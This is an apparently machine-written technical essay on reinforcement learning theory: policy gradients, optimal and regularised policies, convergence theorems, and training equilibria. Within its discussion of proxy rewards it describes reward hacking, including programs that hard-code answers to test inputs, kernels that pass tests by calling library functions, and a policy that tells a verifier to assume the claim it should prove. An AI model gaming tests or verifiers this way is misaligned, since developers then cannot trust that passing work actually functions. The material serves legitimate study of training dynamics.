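# Optimal policies, equilibrium policies and Goodhart's law in trained AI agents

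## Policies, rewards and the updates that training makes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games and to control simulated robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Textbooks describe the aim as finding an optimal policy, which is a way of behaving that earns at least as much reward on average as any other. Training may not produce such a policy, but several arguments about advanced AI systems assume that it does.

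A company might train a language model to write code. The model receives a request, such as one for a function that sorts a list, and writes a program. The training software runs the program against unit tests, each of which compares the program's output on one input with the expected output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal reward function of this kind, which copies the program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. Training repeats this process over many requests, and the pass rate rises.

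Saying that the model "learns the optimal policy" literally means that no other way of spreading probability over programs would earn a higher average score. If nothing limits which policies are possible, and every request has some program that passes, the model would have to produce a passing program every time. A pass rate that rises from 40 to 70 per cent is good evidence that the model has improved, but no evidence that it has learned an optimal policy. A model could also be optimal while always writing a program that returns stored answers for the five lists in the test file, because that program scores 1.0, the same as one that sorts any list.

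### States, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up course, gives the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the situation, and an observation is the part of it that the system can access. An action is a move the system can make. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For a language model, the state is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Since the tests score only the finished program, it is often simpler to treat the whole program as a single action, as the worked examples below do.

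The policy network is the neural network that computes these probabilities, and its adjustable numbers, or parameters, go by the letter θ. For each possible action the network produces a raw score called a logit, z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

Researchers also call the trained system an agent. A policy is a mapping from observations to probabilities, but OpenAI notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably and talk of a policy "trying to maximize reward". The definition doesn't imply trying, so whether anything in the network that computes the policy amounts to trying is an empirical question.

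When a task runs over several steps, the quantity that counts is the return, the total reward over an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Write J(π) for the expected return, the average over everything that chance might do in the environment and in the policy's own sampling. The textbook optimal policy is then

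π* = argmax J(π)

that is, the policy at which J is largest. There can be many, since tied actions are all optimal.

Under this definition, a policy is optimal only relative to a reward function, an environment, a distribution of starting states, and the class of policies over which the argmax is taken. The textbook version takes the argmax over all policies, but a network of fixed size can compute only some of them. A claim that a model is optimal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all four.

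### One policy-gradient update

Ordinary training does not compute that argmax. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods, which move θ a small step in the direction that increases expected reward fastest at the current policy. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the simplest family of these methods and named it REINFORCE.

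An update begins with sampling. The software gives the current model a request x and draws one or more outputs y according to the model's own probabilities. It scores each output to get a reward r, then subtracts a baseline b, a number standing for the score one would have expected anyway. Finally it changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the output. The update makes an output more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference.

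The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected reward as an average. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all outputs, so its gradient is the sum of r(y)·∇π(y). Because ∇π = π·∇log π, that sum equals the average of r(y)·∇log π(y) over outputs drawn from the policy, which the software can estimate by sampling. In a task with many steps, the probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the log turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so training doesn't require a model of the environment. OpenAI's *Proof for Don’t Let the Past Distract You* shows that rewards received before an action contribute zero to that action's gradient term on average, so each action needs weighting only by the rewards that follow it.

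The baseline does not change the average update. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. A good baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose the software samples four programs for one request, only the first passes, and each program's baseline is the mean score of the other three. The passing program gets a weight of 1 and each failing program gets −1/3. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the request contributes nothing to the update. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses this problem with all-or-nothing scores.

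Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that decreases expected reward, and that with a single fixed learning rate α it equals α times the true gradient. A single noisy update can still make the policy worse, and the theorem does not establish how high expected reward can get or whether training reaches that maximum.

### The softmax rule, with numbers

The update is easiest to follow in the tabular case, where every output has a logit of its own that training can move independently. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact rule for a single choice:

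Δz(y) = η · π(y) · A(y)

The step size is η, and A(y) is the advantage, which is the reward of y minus the average reward under the current policy. An output's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. In tasks with many states, the change is also multiplied by how often the policy visits the state.

Suppose a request has two possible answers, a program that passes the tests and one that fails, and the model writes the passing one 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.2, so the passing program has an advantage of 0.8 and the failing one −0.2. With η = 1 (far larger than anyone would use, but convenient), the passing program's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the failing program's logit falls by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives a 25.6 per cent probability of passing, up from 20 per cent.

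Those are averages, but real training works from samples. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the change from a single sample. The sampled output's logit changes by η(1 − P)A, where P is its probability and A its advantage. Every other output's logit changes by −η times its own probability times A. If the model writes the passing program, that program's logit rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it writes the failing one, the passing program's logit rises by 0.04. The model writes the passing program a fifth of the time, so the average rise in that program's logit is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, as above.

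The same averaged step has very different effects from different starting points:

| Probability of passing before | Advantage of the passing program | Change in its logit | Probability of passing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.02% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 25.6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 62.2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99.02% |

The reward function and the optimal policy, which passes every time, are the same in all four rows, but the amount the policy moves differs. At 1 per cent, the passing program has nearly the largest advantage possible, but its probability hardly changes because the model so seldom writes it. At 99 per cent, there is almost nothing left to gain. Mei and colleagues prove that the tabular rule with exact gradients reaches the optimum in the limit, but how long that takes depends on where the policy starts.

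A real network's outputs share parameters, so raising one program's logit also shifts the logits of others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a simple model where a list of numerical features describes each output. The change in an output's logit depends on its own probability and advantage, plus a contribution from every other output in proportion to how much their features overlap. On this account, rewarding a program that stores the test answers would also raise the probability of similar programs. This setting is far simpler than a large language model, but it shows why the tabular rule is only a rough guide to training.

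### Other methods, and where the data come from

Policy gradients are one of several approaches. Value-based methods such as Q-learning train a network to estimate Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Training shrinks the gap between the two sides, and the system acts by picking the action with the highest estimate. The optimum therefore sits inside the training target of Q-learning, whereas it appears nowhere in the REINFORCE formula. Model-based methods use a model of the environment, given or learned, that predicts the next state and the reward, and they plan with it; AlphaZero, the program that plans its moves by tree search, is the famous case. OpenAI's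 *Part 2* warns that planning can exploit errors in a learned model, so that the system does well by the model's predictions and badly in the real environment.

The methods also differ in the data they use. Q-learning can reuse experience from any point in training, while policy-gradient training is almost always on-policy, meaning that each update uses data from the latest version of the policy. The model's current behaviour therefore determines its training data, unlike when a network learns from a fixed set of labelled photographs. If the model stops producing recursive solutions, for example, they disappear from the data, and rewards cannot favour them until the model happens to write one again.

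The "loss" in policy-gradient code misleads people who are used to other kinds of machine learning. OpenAI's *Part 3* explains that the gradient of this loss matches the gradient of performance only at the current parameters and on data from those parameters. After one step the two no longer match, and continuing to minimise the loss on the old batch can drive the loss towards minus infinity while the policy's performance collapses.

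### True and proxy objectives

So far the reward has been whatever the software returns, which usually differs from what the designers want. The company wanted programs that work, which is the true objective, but it rewarded programs for passing tests, which is the proxy objective, the measurable stand-in used in training. In the notation of Shang and colleagues, training maximises the expected value of a proxy reward r_P, and the designers hope that the expected value of the ground-truth reward r_G will rise with it.

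One common proxy is a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the predicted score becomes the reward. This score approximates the true objective, which is whatever the people care about. Because the network is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, it can be wrong about replies unlike the ones people judged.

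Running code involves no guesswork, but a test suite's score can be trusted only if the suite covers everything that matters and its expected answers are right. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states both conditions. In practice, suites miss edge cases. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were asked to write kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips, but passed the tests by calling ready-made functions from PyTorch, a standard programming library. Replacing tests with a formal verifier, software that checks a mathematical proof of correctness, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a policy can cheat a verifier too, most simply by instructing it to assume what the proof should establish.

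The softmax rule shows how such a flaw enters the updates. Suppose the model writes a general sorting program 5 per cent of the time, a program with stored answers 15 per cent of the time, and a failing program otherwise. The average reward is again 0.2, and both passing programs have an advantage of 0.8. One averaged tabular step with η = 1 raises the general program's logit by 0.04 and the stored-answer program's by 0.12. Their probabilities become 5.8 and 18.7 per cent. Both objectives have improved, since the model now writes more programs that pass and more programs that work. But the stored-answer program's lead has grown, only because it was more common to begin with. Studying only optimal policies would not reveal this, because every mixture of the two passing programs is equally optimal under the proxy.

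Three questions remain about any policy this procedure produces: whether training reaches an optimum, where it settles if it doesn't, and how a flawed reward affects the result.

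## When training reaches an optimal policy

Training with some reinforcement learning algorithms has been proven to end at an optimal policy. Each proof uses a particular sense of "optimal" and depends on certain conditions, which determine how much the result implies about a large network that a company trains for a few thousand steps.

### Senses of "optimal"

The most demanding sense of "optimal" compares a policy with every possible probability distribution over outputs. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense when it calls a policy ε-optimal if its expected reward is at most ε below the highest that any policy could earn. If every request has some program that passes the tests, a model with a 95 per cent pass rate is ε-optimal for ε = 0.05.

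A network can compute only some of those policies, so in a weaker sense an optimal policy is the best one that the network can represent. Suppose a small network computes the same features for "sort this list upwards" and "sort this list downwards", so it must answer both in the same way. If 70 per cent of the requests are for ascending order, its best policy is to sort upwards every time, which passes 70 per cent of the tests. A larger network that distinguished the two requests could pass all of them. Training may also fail to find the small network's best policy. It can stop at a local optimum, where every small change to the parameters lowers the expected reward, although some distant setting would raise it. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) is about escaping "myopic local optima".

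A policy can also be optimal only on the training distribution. Expected return averages over the situations that come up in training, so what a policy would do in any other situation doesn't affect it. If no training request involves an empty list, two models that differ only in whether they crash on empty lists earn the same return, and both can be optimal. In tasks with many steps, which states come up also depends on the policy. A robot that always turns left at the first junction may be optimal regardless of what it would do on the right-hand path. Many theorems avoid this problem by assuming that training starts in, or reaches, every state with positive probability.

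In the last sense, a policy is optimal if it maximises the full training objective. In many training runs, that objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises this objective is the regularised optimum, and it can be far from the policy that maximises reward alone.

### The regularised optimum

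For a single request, the regularised objective is

F(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. To find the maximum, define a new policy

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression for the reward back into F makes the reference policy cancel:

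F(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_β(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π_β, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same. So F has exactly one maximum, at π = π_β. This regularised optimum is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer 90 per cent of the time and the better answer 10 per cent of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively, and β = 0.5. The worse answer gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the better answer gets 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.739. Dividing by the total, 1.639, gives the better answer a probability of about 45 per cent. The optimal policy for the training objective therefore still gives the worse answer about 55 per cent of the time.

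A policy that always gave the better answer would earn a reward of 1 and pay a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15, for a score of −0.15. Leaving the model untouched scores 0, and the regularised optimum scores about 0.25. With this β, then, perfect behaviour scores lower than no training at all. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of the better answer at the regularised optimum |
|---|---|
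| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

The formula also gives the single mixture of equally rewarded programs that is optimal under the penalty. In the earlier sorting example, the stored-answer program was three times as common as the general one, and any mixture of the two earned full reward. Because their rewards are equal, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio is still three to one at the regularised optimum for every value of β.

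An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, is a special case in which the reference policy gives every output the same probability. With two answers, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time. Proofs of fast convergence often concern this kind of objective. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) is a recent example, in which "linear" means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step as the policy converges to the regularised optimum.

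### Q-learning with a table

The classic convergence theorem belongs to Q-learning. In its tabular form the algorithm stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of a state and an action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, measured on one piece of experience. Wu (2022) gives the standard form of the theorem, in which the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if every state–action pair is tried infinitely often and the step sizes for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

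A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both conditions. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise eventually die out. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second condition, so with random rewards the estimates can keep fluctuating around the right values indefinitely. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* add that the theorem implicitly assumes a finite number of states and actions.

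The theorem lets the system act almost arbitrarily, even terribly, while it gathers data, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. This is possible because the max in the update uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the system actually takes. The proof relies heavily on this property, which policy-gradient training lacks.

Chen (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Average-Reward Q-Learning with Adaptive Stepsizes*, proves a convergence rate for a version of Q-learning that maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Each state–action pair has its own step size, which depends on how often that pair has been updated, so the proof still treats each pair individually. When a neural network replaces the table, a change to one estimate shifts many others, and the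 tabular theorem no longer applies.

### Policy gradients with exact averages

Convergence is harder to prove for policy-gradient methods because expected reward is not a concave function of the logits, so gradient ascent could stall at a poor policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues nonetheless proved that a tabular softmax policy converges to an optimal one in the limit if the updates use exact gradients, which are computed from true averages instead of samples. For the same setting, Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2020 that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks like 1/t after t steps.

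Their argument rests on one inequality. For a single choice with best action a*,

size of the gradient ≥ π(a*) × (reward of a* − expected reward)

A gradient near zero therefore means that either the policy is nearly optimal or it has almost stopped choosing the best action. If the probability of the best action never falls below some positive number c, the gradient can approach zero only if the shortfall does too, and with a step size of 2/5, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t).

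The bound depends heavily on the constant c. With one passing and one failing program, the probability of passing only rises, so c is the starting pass rate. A model that starts at 20 per cent is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the optimum after 12,500 steps, but for one that starts at 1 per cent, the bound guarantees this only after 5 million steps. These are upper limits, so the true times can be shorter, but a matching lower bound shows that the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/t in the long run.

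With many states the situation can become far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct environments in which the number of steps is at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter; with γ = 0.99 it is 100. The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound is doubly exponential. It applies even to a modest goal, an average shortfall below 0.07 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

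The construction gives the algorithm favorable conditions. Gradients are exact, no state has more than three actions, the initial policy gives every action equal probability, and training starts from every state equally often. Training is still slow because of a chain of key states with delayed rewards. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes t steps, the key state two places later takes at least t^1.5. If an early key state took 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

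This chain is not meant to resemble ordinary tasks, but the result shows that an algorithm can be guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy and still take longer than anyone could wait. The bound of Mei, Xiao and colleagues holds in these environments too. It allows for such slow convergence because the constant in it can be extremely small.

### Natural policy gradient

One remedy for this slowness is natural policy gradient, which removes from the update the factor of the action's probability that makes the softmax rule so slow for rare actions. When the averages are exact and the policy makes a single choice, it raises every logit by η times the action's reward, however rare the action is. One step with η = 1 raises a pass rate of 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent under the plain softmax rule. It raises a pass rate of 20 per cent to 40 per cent, compared with 25.6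 per cent.

Each natural-gradient step multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) and rescales, so it moves the policy to the regularised optimum with the current policy as the reference and β = 1/η. In the example with β = 0.5, repeated steps raise the probability of the better answer from 10 per cent to 45, then 86, then 98.

Two popular training methods, TRPO and PPO, descend from natural policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that with exact averages, natural policy gradient's shortfall shrinks exponentially for any positive step size. Li and colleagues point out that in multi-step environments the number of steps it needs does not grow with the number of states. Both results assume that the algorithm is given the reward of every action, including those it has not tried. Under that assumption, natural policy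 gradient looks better in every way.

### How sampling can lock in a bad action

Real training sees the reward only of what it samples. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show what this does to natural policy gradient in a problem with just two actions. Researchers call such problems bandits, after slot machines, and call the actions arms. The better arm pays 1 and the worse arm pays 0, with no noise. Write p for the probability of the better arm and θ for its log-odds. With baseline b and step size α, one sample changes θ as follows:

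- a draw of the better arm raises θ by α(1 − b)/p
- a draw of the worse arm changes θ by αb/(1 − p)

Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws each arm, so the average update is correct. The average increase in θ over both cases is α, whatever the baseline.

Suppose b = −1, α = 0.5 and p starts at 0.5, and the first draw is the worse arm. Its reward of 0 is above the baseline of −1, so the update makes that arm more likely. The log-odds θ fall by 1 and p drops to 27 per cent. If the worse arm comes up again, p drops to 16 per cent, and after a third time to 9 per cent. A single draw of the better arm at 16 per cent would raise θ by 6.4 and push p above 99 per cent. These rare, large corrections keep the average update right, but a particular run may never get one. Multiplying the chances of drawing the worse arm at every step from the start gives a probability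 of about 24 per cent that a run never tries the better arm.

Chung and colleagues call updates of this kind committal, because drawing an action makes it more likely to be drawn again, whether or not it was good. They ran the two-armed bandit 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run, with the baseline at −1. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs settled on the worse arm. They also prove that for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed positive step size, the probability of settling permanently on the worse arm is above zero.

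Only the difference between reward and baseline enters the update, so rewards of 0 and 1 with a baseline of −1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 2 with no baseline. The experiment's odd-looking baseline therefore also represents the case where someone uses all-positive rewards and forgets to subtract a baseline.

In the two-armed case, any baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because then both kinds of draw raise θ. Baselines are usually justified as a way to reduce variance, and the minimum-variance baseline, 1 − p, works perfectly here because it makes every update equal α. Chung and colleagues use a three-armed bandit that pays 1, 0.7 and 0 to rule out noise as the cause of the problem. They start the policy with logits of 0, 3 and 5, which gives the best arm a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and run natural policy gradient 15 times with each of several baselines.

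With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs end up on the arm that gives a reward of 0.7. That baseline can lie below 0.7, and then each draw of this arm makes the policy more likely to draw it again. Raising or lowering the baseline by 0.5 adds the same amount of variance, so both changes would have the same effect if only variance mattered. But every run reached the best arm with the higher baseline, while runs with the lower one quickly settled on a single arm, which was sometimes the wrong one. The accompanying theorem states that, for some three-armed bandit, the minimum-variance baseline fails with positive probability while another baseline with larger variance succeeds with probability 1.

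These failures depend on a feedback loop between the policy's behaviour and its training data. A bad update makes the policy worse, and the worse policy collects less informative data, which makes the next update worse. Chung and colleagues prove that sampling every action with a large enough probability at each step breaks this loop and restores convergence. Q-learning's convergence theorem assumes that every action continues to be sampled.

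### Why plain policy gradient escapes

All of those failures occur with natural policy gradient. Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) behaves differently in the same bandits, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it in the two-armed case.

The difference is how quickly the probability P of a repeatedly drawn action approaches 1. Under the plain rule, the change in the sampled action's logit contains the factor 1 − P, so it shrinks toward zero as P approaches 1. If the algorithm drew the same action forever, 1 − P would shrink no faster than 1/t under the plain rule, but exponentially under natural policy gradient without a baseline.

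Whether another action is certain to be drawn eventually depends on how fast the chance of drawing one falls. Suppose that chance is 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The probability of never drawing another action in T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero, so another action will eventually be drawn. If the chance instead halves at each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the probability of never drawing another action levels off at about 29 per cent.

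Mei and colleagues turned this observation into a general test in their 2021 paper. An algorithm's committal rate for an action measures how fast that action's probability approaches 1 if the algorithm draws it at every step. If the gap to 1 shrinks like 1/t^κ, the committal rate is κ. The paper proves that an algorithm that learns from its own samples is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, so it has a positive probability of failing, and it can get stuck on any action.

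A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient for training to reach an optimal policy. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of zero. So does natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward, which lowers the probability of each action it samples and never converges.

The same analysis reveals a trade-off for any algorithm that lacks outside information letting it treat the best action differently from the rest. Such an algorithm can either be certain to reach the optimum, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster and risk ending in the wrong place. Mei and colleagues suggest that this may explain why, in practice, the same algorithm often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. Repeating the run is an easy remedy, because if a run fails 22 per cent of the time, the chance that three independent runs all fail is about 1 per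 cent. A significant limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their proofs assume rewards without noise.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient reaches the optimum almost surely, even with noisy rewards, when the baseline is the policy's current expected reward. In the proof, the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, not by limiting their variance, which remains unbounded. This is reassuring for practice, where baselines usually estimate the expected reward. However, the theorem for noisy rewards uses a step size calculated from the true average rewards, which are unknown during training.

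For the plain rule, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that sampled policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 in a bandit with noisy rewards, for any constant learning rate, however large. The proof first uses the 1/t argument above to show that the algorithm cannot keep drawing only one arm for ever, then shows that the policy converges to the best of the arms it keeps drawing. It assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. The result is purely asymptotic, so with a huge learning rate the policy may favour a bad arm for a very long time before it recovers.

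### Results beyond the bandit table

Papers from 2025 and 2026 relax some of these conditions, usually one at a time. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the arbitrary-learning-rate result to policies whose logits are linear functions of given features, so actions share parameters. The result still applies only to bandits and needs its own assumptions about the problem. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) covers environments with many states, for a modified policy gradient. Its proof assumes that every policy reaches every state with at least some minimum probability and that only one policy is optimal.

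The fastest rates assume Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires, roughly, that changing the parameters in any direction always has a noticeable effect on the action probabilities. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) surveys methods that, under this condition, get within ε of the best return with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε^2.5, or even 1/ε². At the second rate, halving the error requires four times as many samples. A softmax policy loses this property as it becomes certain. With two actions, the relevant quantity is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one action. It is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. When the optimal policy passes the tests every time, a softmax policy that approaches it moves towards the region where the condition fails.

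Huang and colleagues address language models most directly. They treat a whole response as one action and ask whether a good starting model guarantees quick training. They measure the starting model by its coverage, the average number of samples it takes to get an optimal response, so lower is better. They prove that REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps, with the exponent growing like 1/√ε, even when the starting model needs at most six samples, the gradients are exact, and every response has its own logit. This happens because the probability of the best response collapses early in training while the average reward keeps rising.

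The best response can lose probability even when its advantage is positive. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The average reward is 0.64, so the two good responses have positive advantages of 0.36 and 0.26. The softmax rule multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so with η = 1 the best response's logit rises by 0.036 and the runner-up's by 0.156. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best response has fallen from 10 to 9.8 per cent, while the average reward has risen to 0.70. In the theorem's construction, the same effect continues until the best response is exponentially rare. Training eventually converges, so the earlier theorems still hold, but the reward curve has a long plateau that an engineer could easily mistake for the end of training.

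For comparison, an engineer could skip training, draw 26 responses from a base model that gives the best response one time in six, and keep the highest-scoring one. This would find the best response 99 per cent of the time.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The table of β values suggests that the penalty has to be very weak to get within ε of the highest reward, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after most of the damage has happened. Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty with regular resets, in which the latest policy becomes the new reference. Each stage then moves the policy a short distance, and the stages add up, as in the sequence from 10 to 45, 86 and 98 per cent. For policies that adjust a linear layer on top of frozen pretrained features, they prove that simplified versions of several current methods, including PPO and GRPO with such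 resets, reach near-optimal policies, and that the resources they need depend on the base model's coverage. The proof doesn't extend to full training of a language model, which changes the features as well.

### Do the conditions ever hold?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to using convergence theorems as evidence about the systems that people worry about. He gives the example of a robot designed to make diamonds. If it tried to visit every state of the world infinitely often, it would soon destroy itself and stop exploring. He argues that fine-tuning a language model won't try every sequence of tokens even once, so even finite-time guarantees would take too long to apply. He adds that a capable system might set its own learning rate to zero, which would violate an assumption of every theorem.

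With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token sequences, far too many for any training run to cover. A better proof can't remove this problem for a theorem that treats each sequence separately.

The usual reply is that engineers who reward a system for reaching a certain place mostly get one that goes there, and that nobody would use methods based on the theory if it failed badly outside its conditions. Turner accepts the observation but denies that it supports the theorem's conclusion. Reliably reaching the rewarded place in training is compatible with many accounts of what the network would do elsewhere.

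Turner has the stronger argument about optimality, although his objection applies to some theorems more than others. It applies fully to Q-learning, where the theorem explicitly assumes that the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often. *Small steps no more* does not need this assumption, because it proves that the algorithm's own randomness provides enough exploration in a bandit. Results for problems with many states do assume that training starts in or reaches every state. The point about self-destruction is strong for a robot but weak for a coding model, because the training software starts each request afresh whatever the last program did.

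Reinforcement learning can succeed in practice well short of an optimal policy. Williams showed that the average update never points toward lower expected reward, and this result doesn't require the agent to visit unseen states. A network can also improve on most requests without seeing them all, because its shared parameters carry over what it learns from one request to another. These two facts can explain why reinforcement learning works, but neither implies that it ends at the best possible policy. Turner says he would distrust the theorems even if visiting states were not a problem, because networks have limited expressive power and their learning dynamics shift over time.

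When the highest possible reward is known, as with tests that pass or fail, we don't need a theorem to show that a model that passes every time on the training requests is optimal on the training distribution. A lower score doesn't settle whether the model is optimal. A pass rate that has stayed at 70 per cent for a week might reflect the best policy the network can represent, a plateau of the kind Huang and colleagues describe, or a point where the updates cancel out although better policies exist.

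## Equilibrium policies: where further updates change nothing

A model whose pass rate has stayed at 70 per cent may have reached a policy at which its updates cancel out. An equilibrium policy is a policy that the training procedure, applied to the data this policy generates, leaves unchanged on average. Write U(θ) for the average update when the model with parameters θ produces the training data. The policy is an equilibrium if

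U(θ) = 0

A single update can still change the model, since some batches contain more passing programs than others by chance, but these changes cancel out over many batches. The condition does not require any particular level of reward. It depends on the training procedure, so a policy can be an equilibrium under one algorithm and not under another.

Langosco, Krueger and Gleave (2022), in *Training Equilibria in Reinforcement Learning*, use "equilibrium" for "policies that are stable under further training". The usage isn't settled. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, train several simulated traders and market makers at once, and use "equilibrium-like configuration" for the state in which further updates no longer change behaviour much. They say they do not claim a Nash equilibrium, the game theory concept most readers will think of first. Other papers use "fixed point" or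 "stationary point".

### Optima, plateaus and Nash equilibria

Under the softmax rule, probability times advantage sets each change, so a model that never writes a passing program does not change. The passing program has a probability of zero. The model always writes the failing program, so that program earns the average reward and has an advantage of zero. A model that always passes does not change either, so both policies are equilibria.

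The two equilibria differ in stability. An equilibrium is stable if training brings the policy back after any small disturbance, and unstable if some small disturbances grow. The failing model's equilibrium is unstable, because if its chance of passing rises to 1 per cent, training raises it further, slowly at first. The perfect model's is stable, because if its pass rate falls to 99 per cent, training moves it back up. Sampling noise constantly disturbs the policy, so training seldom stays at an unstable equilibrium permanently, though it can take a very long time to leave. A softmax policy gives every output some probability, so it can approach these two equilibria but never reach them exactly.

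If the average update is the true gradient of expected return, every local optimum, including the global one, is an equilibrium, because the gradient there is zero. If the average update differs from that gradient, an equilibrium need not be even a local optimum. The model with a 1 per cent pass rate is on a plateau, where the average update is small but not zero, so its policy is not an equilibrium.

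A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. With a single player, this means the policy is globally optimal. A single model stuck at a local optimum that is not global is therefore at a training equilibrium but not at a Nash equilibrium.

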